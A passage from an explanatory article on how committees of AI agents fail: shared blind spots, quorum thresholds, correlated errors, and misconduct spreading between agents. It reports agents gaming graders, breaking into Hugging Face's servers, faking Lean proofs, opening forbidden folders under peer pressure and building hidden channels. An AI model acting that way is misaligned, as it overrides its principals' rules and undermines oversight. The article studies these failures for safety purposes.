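| Diverse modules (deVadoss and Artzt) | Members vote on a fixed list of actions. | The claim has no effect unless the group weights votes by confidence. | A mistake shared by a quorum carries the vote. |
| DecentLLMs (Jo) | Evaluators grade each answer on five criteria. | Workers state no confidence, so there is nothing to inflate. | Eight honest evaluators withstood six colluders but not seven. |
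| CP-WBFT (Zheng and colleagues) | A program extracts each answer, and the most confident one wins. | The faulty member's answer wins. | Each member rates itself, so an honest but overconfident member can also win. |
| Self-Anchored Consensus (Lee and colleagues) | Each member grades the answers it receives. | Receivers ignore the claim. | A poor judge may discard correct answers or keep wrong ones. |

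### The price of suspicion

A member that can solve the problem itself can check what others tell it. But in much of the committee's work, members have to rely on reports about things they haven't seen. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments on this situation, both with the company's own Claude models.

In the first, a listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts each cover part of the world and send the listener reports that overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about matters that affect the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable, but because the reports overlap, a false one will eventually contradict an honest one.

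Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios. Anthropic compared them with a simple rule that excludes a scout once two others have contradicted it. Ordinary code could apply this rule for the committee, but the rule assumes that there is only one liar. Two colluding scouts could contradict an honest one and have it excluded.

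The second experiment uses a "hidden profile", a task that psychologists developed to study human groups. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, and only individual agents know the facts that favour the right one. For the group to succeed, an agent has to recognise that its private knowledge matters and say so, and the others have to believe it over what looks like a consensus.

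Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option by majority vote in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the difficulty of the decision does not explain the groups' errors. Anthropic compares the result with findings that people often fail to mention what only they know, or stop pressing it once the group seems to agree.

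| Experiment | Mythos 5 | Other Claude models | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four scouts lies | About 85% correct | As low as 62% (Sonnet models) | The listener believes the liar. |
| Decisive facts are held privately | About 85% correct | 17–36% | The group ignores what only one member knows. |

Anthropic argues that no general level of trust can fix both problems, because more sceptical agents might catch more lies but would also dismiss more lone members who are right. Its experiments don't test this directly, because they didn't vary how suspicious the agents were. The clearest evidence that suspicion can do harm comes from Berdoz and colleagues' number game, in which a warning about saboteurs was enough to make agreement rarer. Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, which suggests that a more capable model can get better at deciding whom to believe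 without becoming more or less trusting overall.

Most of the defences described above would fail when only one member is right. If one committee member discovers that the old server holds the payroll key, it loses a plain vote by six to one. Evaluators who don't know about the key would probably grade its objection low, so the median grade would be low too. Under Self-Anchored Consensus, each of the other members would check the objection against its own knowledge, find no support for it and perhaps discard it. Under CP-WBFT, the member could win by claiming full confidence, but a lying member could do the same. The published tests barely examined this weakness because they used questions that a capable agent could answer by itself.

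Human institutions weigh claims by who makes them and what evidence supports them. Anthropic cites courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. AI agents usually have no reputation to lose, and the agents they work with don't remember their past behaviour.

The committee may do better to ask for evidence that others can check. A member that finds the key can point to the line in the payroll system's settings that refers to the old server, and its colleagues can open the file themselves. The company could let any single member pause a vote by producing such evidence, while still requiring five approvals before a change goes ahead. A Byzantine member could abuse this rule to stall every change, so the company would also need to limit how many unfounded objections a member may raise.

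## What if members follow every rule and are wrong together?

A member that finds the payroll key can show the others the evidence. But if no member finds it, all seven can commit an epistemic fault, which is an honest misjudgement that breaks no protocol rule. He and Yu call it the Honest Quorum Problem when enough members make this mistake to pass a harmful change.

In He and Yu's opening example, an operator asks to give a software account write access to a company's live systems, which it could previously only read. Several AI agents examine the same evidence and policies, and enough of them vote to approve the change. It removes a separation the company needed between systems, but the voting record shows no problem.

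Members' mistakes threaten safety when they are coherent, meaning that they support the same wrong result. Scattered mistakes, such as rejecting a sound change, abstaining, running out of time or giving incompatible answers, threaten liveness.

In a yes-or-no vote, false approvals always count together, whatever the members' reasons. One member may approve switching off the database server because it found a backup, and another because it believes the server is empty. He and Yu's protocol counts approvals together only if members also report the same "semantic class", roughly the same account of what the change would do. The committee could apply this by asking each member to list the systems that a change affects, and counting only approvals with matching lists. This would split up some false approvals, but also some approvals of sound changes.

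### What a count of votes leaves open

He and Yu construct a case much like the payroll one to prove that agreement does not guarantee a valid decision. No member is Byzantine, but enough members sign an approval of a harmful change to satisfy the voting rule, so a correct agreement protocol leads every member to record the change as approved.

A cleverer way of counting votes doesn't help. Suppose a rule's only input is the voting record, meaning who signed, when, and how each member voted. If the rule ever approves anything, some record leads it to approve. That same record can occur when nobody needs the server and when the server holds the payroll key, so the rule must approve in both cases. If nothing limits how honest members err, they might produce this record for the harmful change every time. The same argument applies if some members' votes have more weight than others'.

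Unlimited error is an extreme assumption, but the proof shows that a safe committee needs something besides votes. He and Yu list four possibilities: a procedure that determines with certainty whether a change is valid, a trusted outside checker, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest members will approve the same harmful change. The company might get independent evidence by disconnecting a copy of the server in a test system and running a full quarter's payroll.

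Adding copies of the same model to a committee does not add independent judgment, because the copies share its blind spots. A shared blind spot can produce a common-mode failure, in which one hidden cause makes many participants fail at once. As long as the copies have enough votes to approve a change by themselves, He and Yu prove that the committee's risk of approving a harmful change is at least the probability of such a failure.

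### Thresholds that allow for honest error

He and Yu extend the quorum conditions with two new limits. Let e be the largest number of honest members that will approve the same harmful change. Let u be the largest number of honest members that will fail to give a usable approval to a sound one, whether they reject it, abstain, answer too late or answer in a form the software can't match with the others. As before, N is the number of members, f the limit on Byzantine ones and q the number of votes required. The committee then needs

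q > f + e,

2q − N > f,

q ≤ N − f − u.

The first condition ensures that the traitors and the mistaken members together can't form a quorum. The second is the overlap condition, which prevents two opposite decisions. It doesn't contain e, because a member that judges wrongly still votes only once. The third ensures that a sound change can get enough usable approvals if every traitor stays silent.

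Suppose the company expects one Byzantine member, at most two false approvals from honest members and at most one unusable vote, so f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1. The first condition requires at least four votes, the second requires at least five, and the third allows no more than five, so five is the only threshold that works. It would still work at e = 3. At e = 4, the committee would need six votes to be safe but could count on only five for a sound change, so no threshold would work.

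| Assumptions for seven members | Fewest votes that are safe | Most votes the committee can count on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1, e = 2, u = 1 | 5 | 5 | Five votes work. |
| f = 1, e = 4, u = 1 | 6 | 5 | No threshold works. |
| f = 2, e = 2, u = 0 | 5 | 5 | Five votes work. |
| f = 2, e = 2, u = 1 | 5 | 4 | No threshold works. |

The last two rows use the committee's original allowance of two traitors. Seven members are then enough only if every honest member approves every sound change. The company can tolerate honest mistakes by assuming fewer traitors or by adding members.

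If the company instead included honest members that wrongly approve in its Byzantine count, the classical bound would require N ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, or ten members for f = 1 and e = 2. The extra members would guard against double voting, which mistaken members don't do, and the bound doesn't account for unusable votes.

### What independence is worth

The limit e depends heavily on whether members err independently. Suppose each of the seven wrongly approves 10% of harmful changes. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly k of them err on a given change is

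C(7, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from seven. Adding the results for five, six and seven gives about 0.018%, or one harmful change in 5,700.

Now suppose a shared cause misleads all seven members on 2% of harmful changes. On the rest they err independently, often enough to keep each member's overall error rate at 10%. Five or more members then err together on about 2% of harmful changes. The committee approves over a hundred times as many harmful changes as it would if all errors were independent, although testing any single member would give the same result in both cases.

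Comparing members two at a time shows that their errors are related, but not how often five will fail at once. In the case with the shared cause, the correlation between any two members' errors is about 0.18, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together. The correlation would be the same if four random members erred together on 9.3% of harmful changes and one random member erred alone on another 32.9%. Each member would still err 10% of the time, but five would never err together. He and Yu make the same point in general terms and conclude that a company has to measure how many members fail on the same request.

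### Estimating e and u

They propose estimating e and u by running the whole committee on requests whose correct answers are known from executable tests, automatic policy checks or documented expert review. The company counts the false approvals for each harmful request and chooses an accepted risk, δ. It then sets e to the smallest number such that, with 95% confidence, fewer than a fraction δ of harmful requests receive more than e false approvals. It estimates u the same way from the sound requests.

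The accepted risk, δ, determines whether e reflects a shared failure. He and Yu use 5% in an example. If six honest members have the error rates above and their errors are independent, more than two of them wrongly approve 1.6% of harmful changes. If a shared cause misleads all six on 2% of harmful changes, the figure is 2.9%. Both figures are below 5%, so e is 2 either way, and the company would set the same threshold despite the shared cause. At an accepted risk of 1%, e would be 3 with independent errors and 6 with the shared cause, and in the second case no threshold would work.

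Showing that a risk is small also takes a large sample. If none of 500 harmful test requests gets more than e false approvals, the company can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.6% of such requests would. To support a claim of one in a million, it would need about three million test requests with no exceptions.

The estimates apply only to requests like those in the test. An attacker who knows what the company tested can choose something unusual, such as an ambiguous request to undo an earlier change. He and Yu suggest that estimates should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if anyone changes a member's model, its tools or the documents it consults. Providers can update a rented model without telling the customer, so the company would have to keep rerunning a set of test requests to detect such updates.

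He and Yu have designed this study but not carried it out. Their example uses hypothetical figures to compare seven copies of one model, for which no threshold works, with a mixed committee that can operate with a threshold of five votes. The paper is a preprint. Its authors belong to OpenKedge, whose research programme also proposes a system for issuing and enforcing this kind of approval, so they have a stake in the problem being important. The proofs are short enough for readers to check themselves, but other researchers would need to measure whether e is small enough in real committees.

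### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption statistically in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

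Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs.

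Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults that the researchers examined all appeared at both universities, so similar teaching doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, and that different people make the same mistakes on them.

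Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested, and said that using more versions might still achieve the required reliability. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misdescribing their work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the original entry test of 200 inputs. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

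Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, even though a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues attribute most failures to weaknesses in the specification, but in their analysis they treat this mistake as a program error and identify a real ambiguity only in the rules for comparing angles.

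Majority voting across every possible group of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group. More than half of the original average came from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst group of three failed 419 times, which is also the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed together within each of the three languages. This match suggests that voting removed individual mistakes but left the shared geometrical error, which the third program could not correct when the other two had it.

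None of the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed at all. A group drawn only from those would have been perfect on this test, even though all its members came from one source. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it shows that the quality of members can matter more than their variety.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

AI agents on a committee can make the same errors when answering questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

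Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but only by about two percentage points on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect, with a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy adding more than five points. Replacing seven mediocre models with seven excellent ones from different providers may therefore reduce errors but increase the share that several models make together. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

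Other studies express the overlap as a number of independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models that judged other models' outputs. The standard formula for equally correlated voters is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation),

which gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate commercial models, including those from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrives at an even lower figure, as its title indicates. An effective number is a useful warning, but because it comes from an average it has the same weakness as pairwise correlation, and it can't tell the company how often five members will fail at once.

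Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events mislead every forecaster, but the study cites typical values of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds.

Polling many models can be worse than asking one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, but they are probably only part of the explanation, because the vote also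 included weaker models and the best model could be identified only after seeing the results.

### Thirty agents, one branch name

Agents that share a model can also cause trouble when none of them makes a factual error. Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment and asked them to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them created a branch, or separate line of development, in the shared code and named it "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built either a program that renders realistic images or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have talked to one another to avoid the overlap. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

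The name is a good one, and it caused harm only because many agents chose it at once. The same thing happened on a larger scale when Anthropic gave agents jobs to run on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

The committee could fail in this way even if no member makes a wrong judgement. If all seven members respond to a request by starting the same heavy search of the company's storage, they may slow the storage so much that every search exceeds the ten-minute limit. All seven votes would then be unusable, and the threshold allows for only one. A shared schedule for searches would prevent this. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on such rules might help, depending on the model and its instructions.

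Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than the ones in the experiment did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. The company's committee is closer to the experiment than to ordinary use, because its members receive the same request at the same time and start from the same instructions unless someone varies them.

### What mixing models achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much different kinds of variety contribute. Twelve models, most of them small or at least a year old, wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages and with three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and had the rest vote in groups of three and five. They then compared the improvement from voting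 with what independent failures would have produced.

Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The table shows how this percentage changed with the make-up of the group.

| What the five programs share or vary | Share of the expected gain if all five are the same | Share if they differ |
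|---|---|---|
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 24% | 44% |

Changing the prompt therefore added almost nothing to the benefit of voting. Changing the model nearly doubled the benefit, but still achieved less than half of what was possible. Going from three programs to five hardly changed the percentage. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values that a problem allows. This is a problem for the committee, because a key that other systems need once a quarter is also an unusual case.

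Single-model groups were still correct more often overall, at 94% compared with 91% for mixed groups. A likely reason is that strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they made up more of the single-model groups. The percentages in the table measure how well a group uses its members, not how good the members are. A company needs both good members and a group that uses them well.

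Mixing models works better when they are chosen by their measured failures. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the overlap in failures between OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was a third of that between the two most similar weak models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more hopeful about voting, arguing that agreement among separately trained models can select correct answers better than a model trained to grade steps of reasoning. In its mathematical analysis, the decisive condition is that the models' errors are uncorrelated. The company can test for this condition on its own requests and keep models that rarely fail on the same ones.

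The thresholds also limit how many members may share a model. With one Byzantine member and five votes required, three honest members with the same blind spot can't pass a harmful change, because the Byzantine member's vote gives them only four, but four such members could. The limit is stricter for sound changes, since if a shared quirk makes just two honest members reject one and the Byzantine member stays silent, only four approvals remain and the change fails. A company that wants both safety and liveness under these assumptions therefore needs a different model for every member, or has to accept that some sound changes will fail.

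Even seven different models would fail together if they all relied on the same forged backup log. He and Yu warn that shared evidence can outweigh any difference between models. To vary the evidence, the company could have one member read the log, another restore a few files from the backup, and a third check which programs have contacted the server during the past year. However, members with unusual tools or less capable models may give more unusable votes, which raises u. He and Yu propose varying the model, provider, prompt, source documents and tools one at a time to find out which lowers e. So far, the measurements mainly cover models, providers and prompts.

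## What happens when misbehaviour spreads from one agent to another?

Members that share a blind spot can fail together without communicating. A member can also go wrong because of what it sees other members do, which the classical bound, N > 3f, does not account for. Under that bound, the committee of seven can tolerate two Byzantine members but no more. If one member's misconduct leads others to copy it, the number of faulty members depends on how members influence each other and may exceed the limit the company chose in advance.

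### Static, adaptive and mobile faults

Researchers in distributed computing often imagine an adversary that takes over members of the group, and they classify it by when it chooses which members to take over. A static adversary chooses before the protocol starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses during the protocol, based on the messages it has seen. A mobile adversary can also release one member and take over another, so every member may be faulty at some point.

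| Faulty set | What the limit f covers | Example for the committee (f = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The same f members throughout | Two agents contain a flaw from the day the company installs them. |
| Adaptive | f members in total | An attacker reads the discussion and then takes over the two members whose votes look decisive. |
| Mobile | f members at any one time | An attacker controls two members on Monday and two others on Tuesday, after the company has restored the first two. |

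When all seven members vote, it doesn't matter whether the adversary is static or adaptive, because the quorum is chosen to tolerate any two faulty members. It does matter when a large group saves computation by letting a small random panel decide. A static adversary that controls a tenth of the group will rarely hold most of the seats on a panel, but an adaptive one can wait for the draw and then take over the members chosen. Against a mobile adversary, a group has to restore members at least as fast as they are taken over, which is why Castro and Liskov restart their replicas at regular intervals.

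All three models assume an adversary that can control at most f members at once, but misconduct that spreads by imitation has no such limit. Suppose a faulty member causes an average of r colleagues to misbehave before the company notices and restores it. If r is 0.5, the outbreak dies out after producing an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 faulty members, including the first, though some outbreaks will be larger. If r is 2, the number of faulty members grows from 1 to 2 to 4 and soon exceeds f.

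With a third faulty member, the committee loses both its guarantees, because the three can cause opposite decisions by voting both ways or block every decision by staying silent. Five faulty members can pass a harmful change without any honest votes.

Adding members delays failure only slightly. A group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine members, and a group of seventy can tolerate 23. If one member is faulty at the start and each faulty member corrupts one other per hour, the number of faulty members doubles every hour. The group of seven then exceeds its limit after two hours, and the group of seventy after five.

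### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

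OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone, but accidentally gave many of them impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in a shared software store, and began leaving notes there. Three hours after the first note, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

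Most of this traffic was about ways to deceive the program that graded the tasks. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, where the agents hoped to learn how the grader worked. It shared the method, and about 700 agents, or 58% of those on the message board, joined the attack. A group of 1,200 that had to reach agreement could tolerate at most 399 Byzantine members, or just under a third.

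That percentage depends heavily on which agents count as members. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. But the attackers made up at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. A threat model that states f as a share of the group therefore also has to define which agents belong to the group.

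The agents also shared a false belief that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers. They had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours and, according to METR, could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI had built no such check. Much of their later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get around the check they wrongly assumed existed.

OpenAI's plan for the test assumed that agents had no way to communicate, but the agents built one. Agents had already used the same software store as a message board in May. OpenAI erased that board's successor on 6 July, and the agents started another two days later. In *Import AI 472*, Clark reports a separate case from June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki. Those agents had permission to read the internet but not to write on it.

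The board also shows a limit of restoring members, the standard defence against mobile faults. Some agents' working environments reset during the test. METR notes that a reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, where the restored agent and all the others could read them. If the company restarts a committee member but keeps the shared discussion, the member may become faulty again as soon as it reads the old messages.

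### What the logs show about peer influence

The records leave little doubt that agents passed one another the means to misbehave. One agent found and posted working Hugging Face credentials, which others then used. Agents also assigned each other work. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine whose assignments traced back to a single coordinating agent. On the morning of the attack, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that the first method worked.

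Some agents cited their peers as a reason to continue. One recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Peers could also restrain an agent. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

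Nobody reran the test without the message board, so we can only infer how many agents would have attacked without seeing others do it. METR had AI agents sort the stated reasons of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 said they wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 said another agent had given them the job, and 21 mentioned helping peers or strengthening the group. These categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail.

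Two other explanations would produce similar records. First, the agents that used the board may have been unusually easy to persuade, because, as Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Second, the agents may have learned to join in during training rather than from their peers. OpenAI reports that it trained the main model during a period when agents were using an unintended message board, and Anderson says OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinator made them more deferential to other agents.

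METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR thinks the safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions, though it did not investigate this. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can join an attack within hours without anyone instructing them to, but the conditions were too unusual to estimate how often deployed agents would do the same.

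### Fourteen cheats in a hundred

A Google DeepMind case study, published on 3 September 2026 and reported by The Indian Express, describes misconduct spreading through a group of agents that could communicate freely. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents had a bulletin board, private messages and a library that automatically received every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that attempts to cheat would earn no credit.

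In the first hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one discovered that it could make a conjecture trivially true by changing what its symbols meant, without changing its wording. The grader accepted the result, and the library offered it to everyone as a model proof. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that nine agents used the trick without hesitation and five more used it after first refusing. Another 24 refused and protested. The other 62 never noticed the trick and kept working on honest proofs until no problems were left.

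The five agents that started cheating late had seen fake proofs enter the library without consequences, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". They were also losing, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted the first accepted proof. Clark reports that some gave up on honest work after cheaters had repeatedly beaten them to a result. They resemble the rational members in Aiyer and colleagues' model, which follow a rule until they gain more by breaking it. Each cheater also made honesty less rewarding for everyone else.

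Only 14% of the agents cheated, well below a third, yet they ruined nearly half of the task. The one-third bound didn't protect against this because it covers only decisions made by a quorum. Here, one agent and an automatic grader could permanently close a problem, so a single cheating agent could have started filling the library with fakes.

Suppose a proof could enter the library only after five members of a random panel of seven had approved it. With 14 cheats among the 100 agents, the chance of drawing at least five cheats is about 1 in 2,100. This figure assumes that honest reviewers would recognise a fake and that the cheats couldn't win over panel members after the draw. An adaptive adversary would win them over, and a group in which misconduct is spreading might do the same.

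The committee has the same weakness if its members hold the passwords to the servers they vote on, because one member could then switch off the database server without getting five approvals.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 protested and 14 cheated. The protesters audited proofs, warned colleagues, announced a boycott and filed bug reports, some with proposed repairs. None of this stopped the cheating, because agents could neither remove a fake proof nor sanction whoever had submitted it. They could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over.

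In the Hugging Face incident, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The difference may come from the model or from the kind of agent that found OpenAI's board. It may also come from the fact that the DeepMind agents had somewhere to send a complaint, since some of OpenAI's agents noted that they had no way to report what they saw.

The DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents open, monitored channels, along with rules and graduated penalties that the group can apply. They think agents without a legitimate channel will build a hidden one. OpenAI's agents did build one, but DeepMind's experiment didn't test this prediction because every agent had the official channels. The trick also spread from one agent to the next through the shared library. According to The Next Web, the cheating occurred again in independent runs, though the agents in all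 of them could see one another's accepted proofs.

### Changing sides in front of a colleague

To isolate the influence of peers, an experiment has to vary what they do and hold everything else constant. Check Point, which sells security software, ran such an experiment, and its engineer describes it in a newspaper article, Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a forbidden folder. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with messages from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the messages in advance.

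| What teammates did | Agent opened the folder | Without this influence |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the ban no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that breaking the rule would do less harm | 9% | 33% |
| Asked it to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One promised to comply, then opened the folder | 48% | 33% |
| Four promised to comply, then opened the folder | 74% | 44% |
| Eight promised to comply, then opened the folder | 98% | 44% |

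Open persuasion made the agent more obedient, but watching teammates change their minds made it less obedient. Laurmaa suggests that the agent recognises an argument for breaking a rule as pressure, but treats a change of mind as a sign that its teammates have learned something new. A Byzantine member could exploit this by first joining the honest members in opposing a harmful change and then switching to support it.

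In the rows for four and eight teammates, the influence could also reinforce itself. Suppose ten such agents shared a real board and all initially promised to comply. At the starting rate of 44%, about four would open the folder unprompted. If they reported it, the others would face the situation in which the agent gave in 74% of the time. Laurmaa adds that messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones.

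The starting rate is also the experiment's main weakness. Check Point adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time, which makes any influence easy to see. The experiment doesn't test an agent that almost never opens a forbidden folder on its own, and such an agent might ignore eight defectors. The test used one model, which Laurmaa does not name, and the article ends by promoting a Check Point product for the problem. The difference between 44% and 98% over hundreds of runs is too large to dismiss as chance, but other researchers would have to repeat the test with other models and with rules that agents normally keep.

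The agent hardly ever revealed the influence. In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's change of mind, it never cited a teammate as the reason, and about 90% of the time it gave no reason at all. If OpenAI's agents were similar, the share that mentioned helping their peers, 21 in 100, would be a poor measure of how many were influenced by them. An investigator would need to know what each agent had read before it acted.

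Independent research supports part of the finding. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested 13 models from several companies on factual questions and found that all of them made more errors when influenced by a group. The effect was brief for some models, such as GPT-5, whose rate of shifting toward the group's version was 31% in the short term but under 2% in the long term. However, the study measured wrong answers, not rule-breaking, and even a brief effect could matter when an agent can open a folder or approve a change in a moment.

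Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the spread of ideas between agents more directly in *Mind Viruses* (2026). According to Anderson, they found that the risks are currently easy to mitigate. He adds that one possible reason for caution is that researchers may find it hard to invent ideas as contagious as those that would arise in a real group. Their result is compatible with Check Point's, since an influence that is strong when nobody guards against it can still be easy to mitigate. Memory may make mitigation harder. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that auditing or disabling agents' memory is not enough, and the DeepMind agent that found the trick saved it in its memory for future runs.

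### Misalignment that depends on context

An agent's misalignment depends on context if it pursues an unwanted outcome in some situations but neither pursues it nor plans for it in others. Anderson argues that the Hugging Face incident shows this kind of misalignment. OpenAI's agents had no evident interest in Hugging Face until they faced an impossible task and saw a possible way to pass it. Many accounts of dangerous AI describe a different danger, in which a model has a lasting hidden goal that it pursues in every situation and conceals until it can succeed.

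Copies of one model share such dispositions, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave will probably do the same to others that encounter it, even if they don't coordinate. Anderson describes two ways this can happen. Misconduct can pass from agent to agent, as in DeepMind's library, or many agents can encounter the same trigger in their environment, such as a file in a shared code repository. Filtering messages helps only against the first.

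An average is therefore a poor basis for the committee's f, just as it is for the limit on shared honest errors. If all seven members run on one model, and one request in fifty makes that model cheat, the average number of faulty members per request is 0.14, but all seven are faulty whenever such a request arrives.

This failure doesn't require a lasting hidden goal, so evidence that a model has none would not rule it out. Anderson therefore criticises safety arguments that depend on such evidence. He also recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family than its members, so that the same situation is less likely to make both the monitor and the members misbehave. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since all 13 models in the study of collective misremembering were susceptible to some degree.

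Anderson accepts that failures of this kind are less dangerous than a coordinated plot by agents with a shared hidden goal, because the agents have not prepared in advance. But he expects groups of rogue agents to become more ambitious than their members were at the start. He argues that agents with large goals have more reason to recruit others, and that the groups that survive attempts to remove them will be the most persistent. The only large case so far gives mixed support. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after losing it, but they used it for the same modest purpose as before, passing a test.

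## Does aligning each agent make the group aligned?

A group of agents can produce a bad outcome when one member's misconduct spreads, but it can also do so when every member does exactly what its principal wants. A member is aligned if it serves its own principal, while a group is aligned if the joint outcome is acceptable to all the members' principals and to anyone else it affects.

All seven members of the committee act for one company, so they don't serve competing interests. The two kinds of alignment are easiest to tell apart when agents act for different companies.

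### Two loyal agents, one bad result

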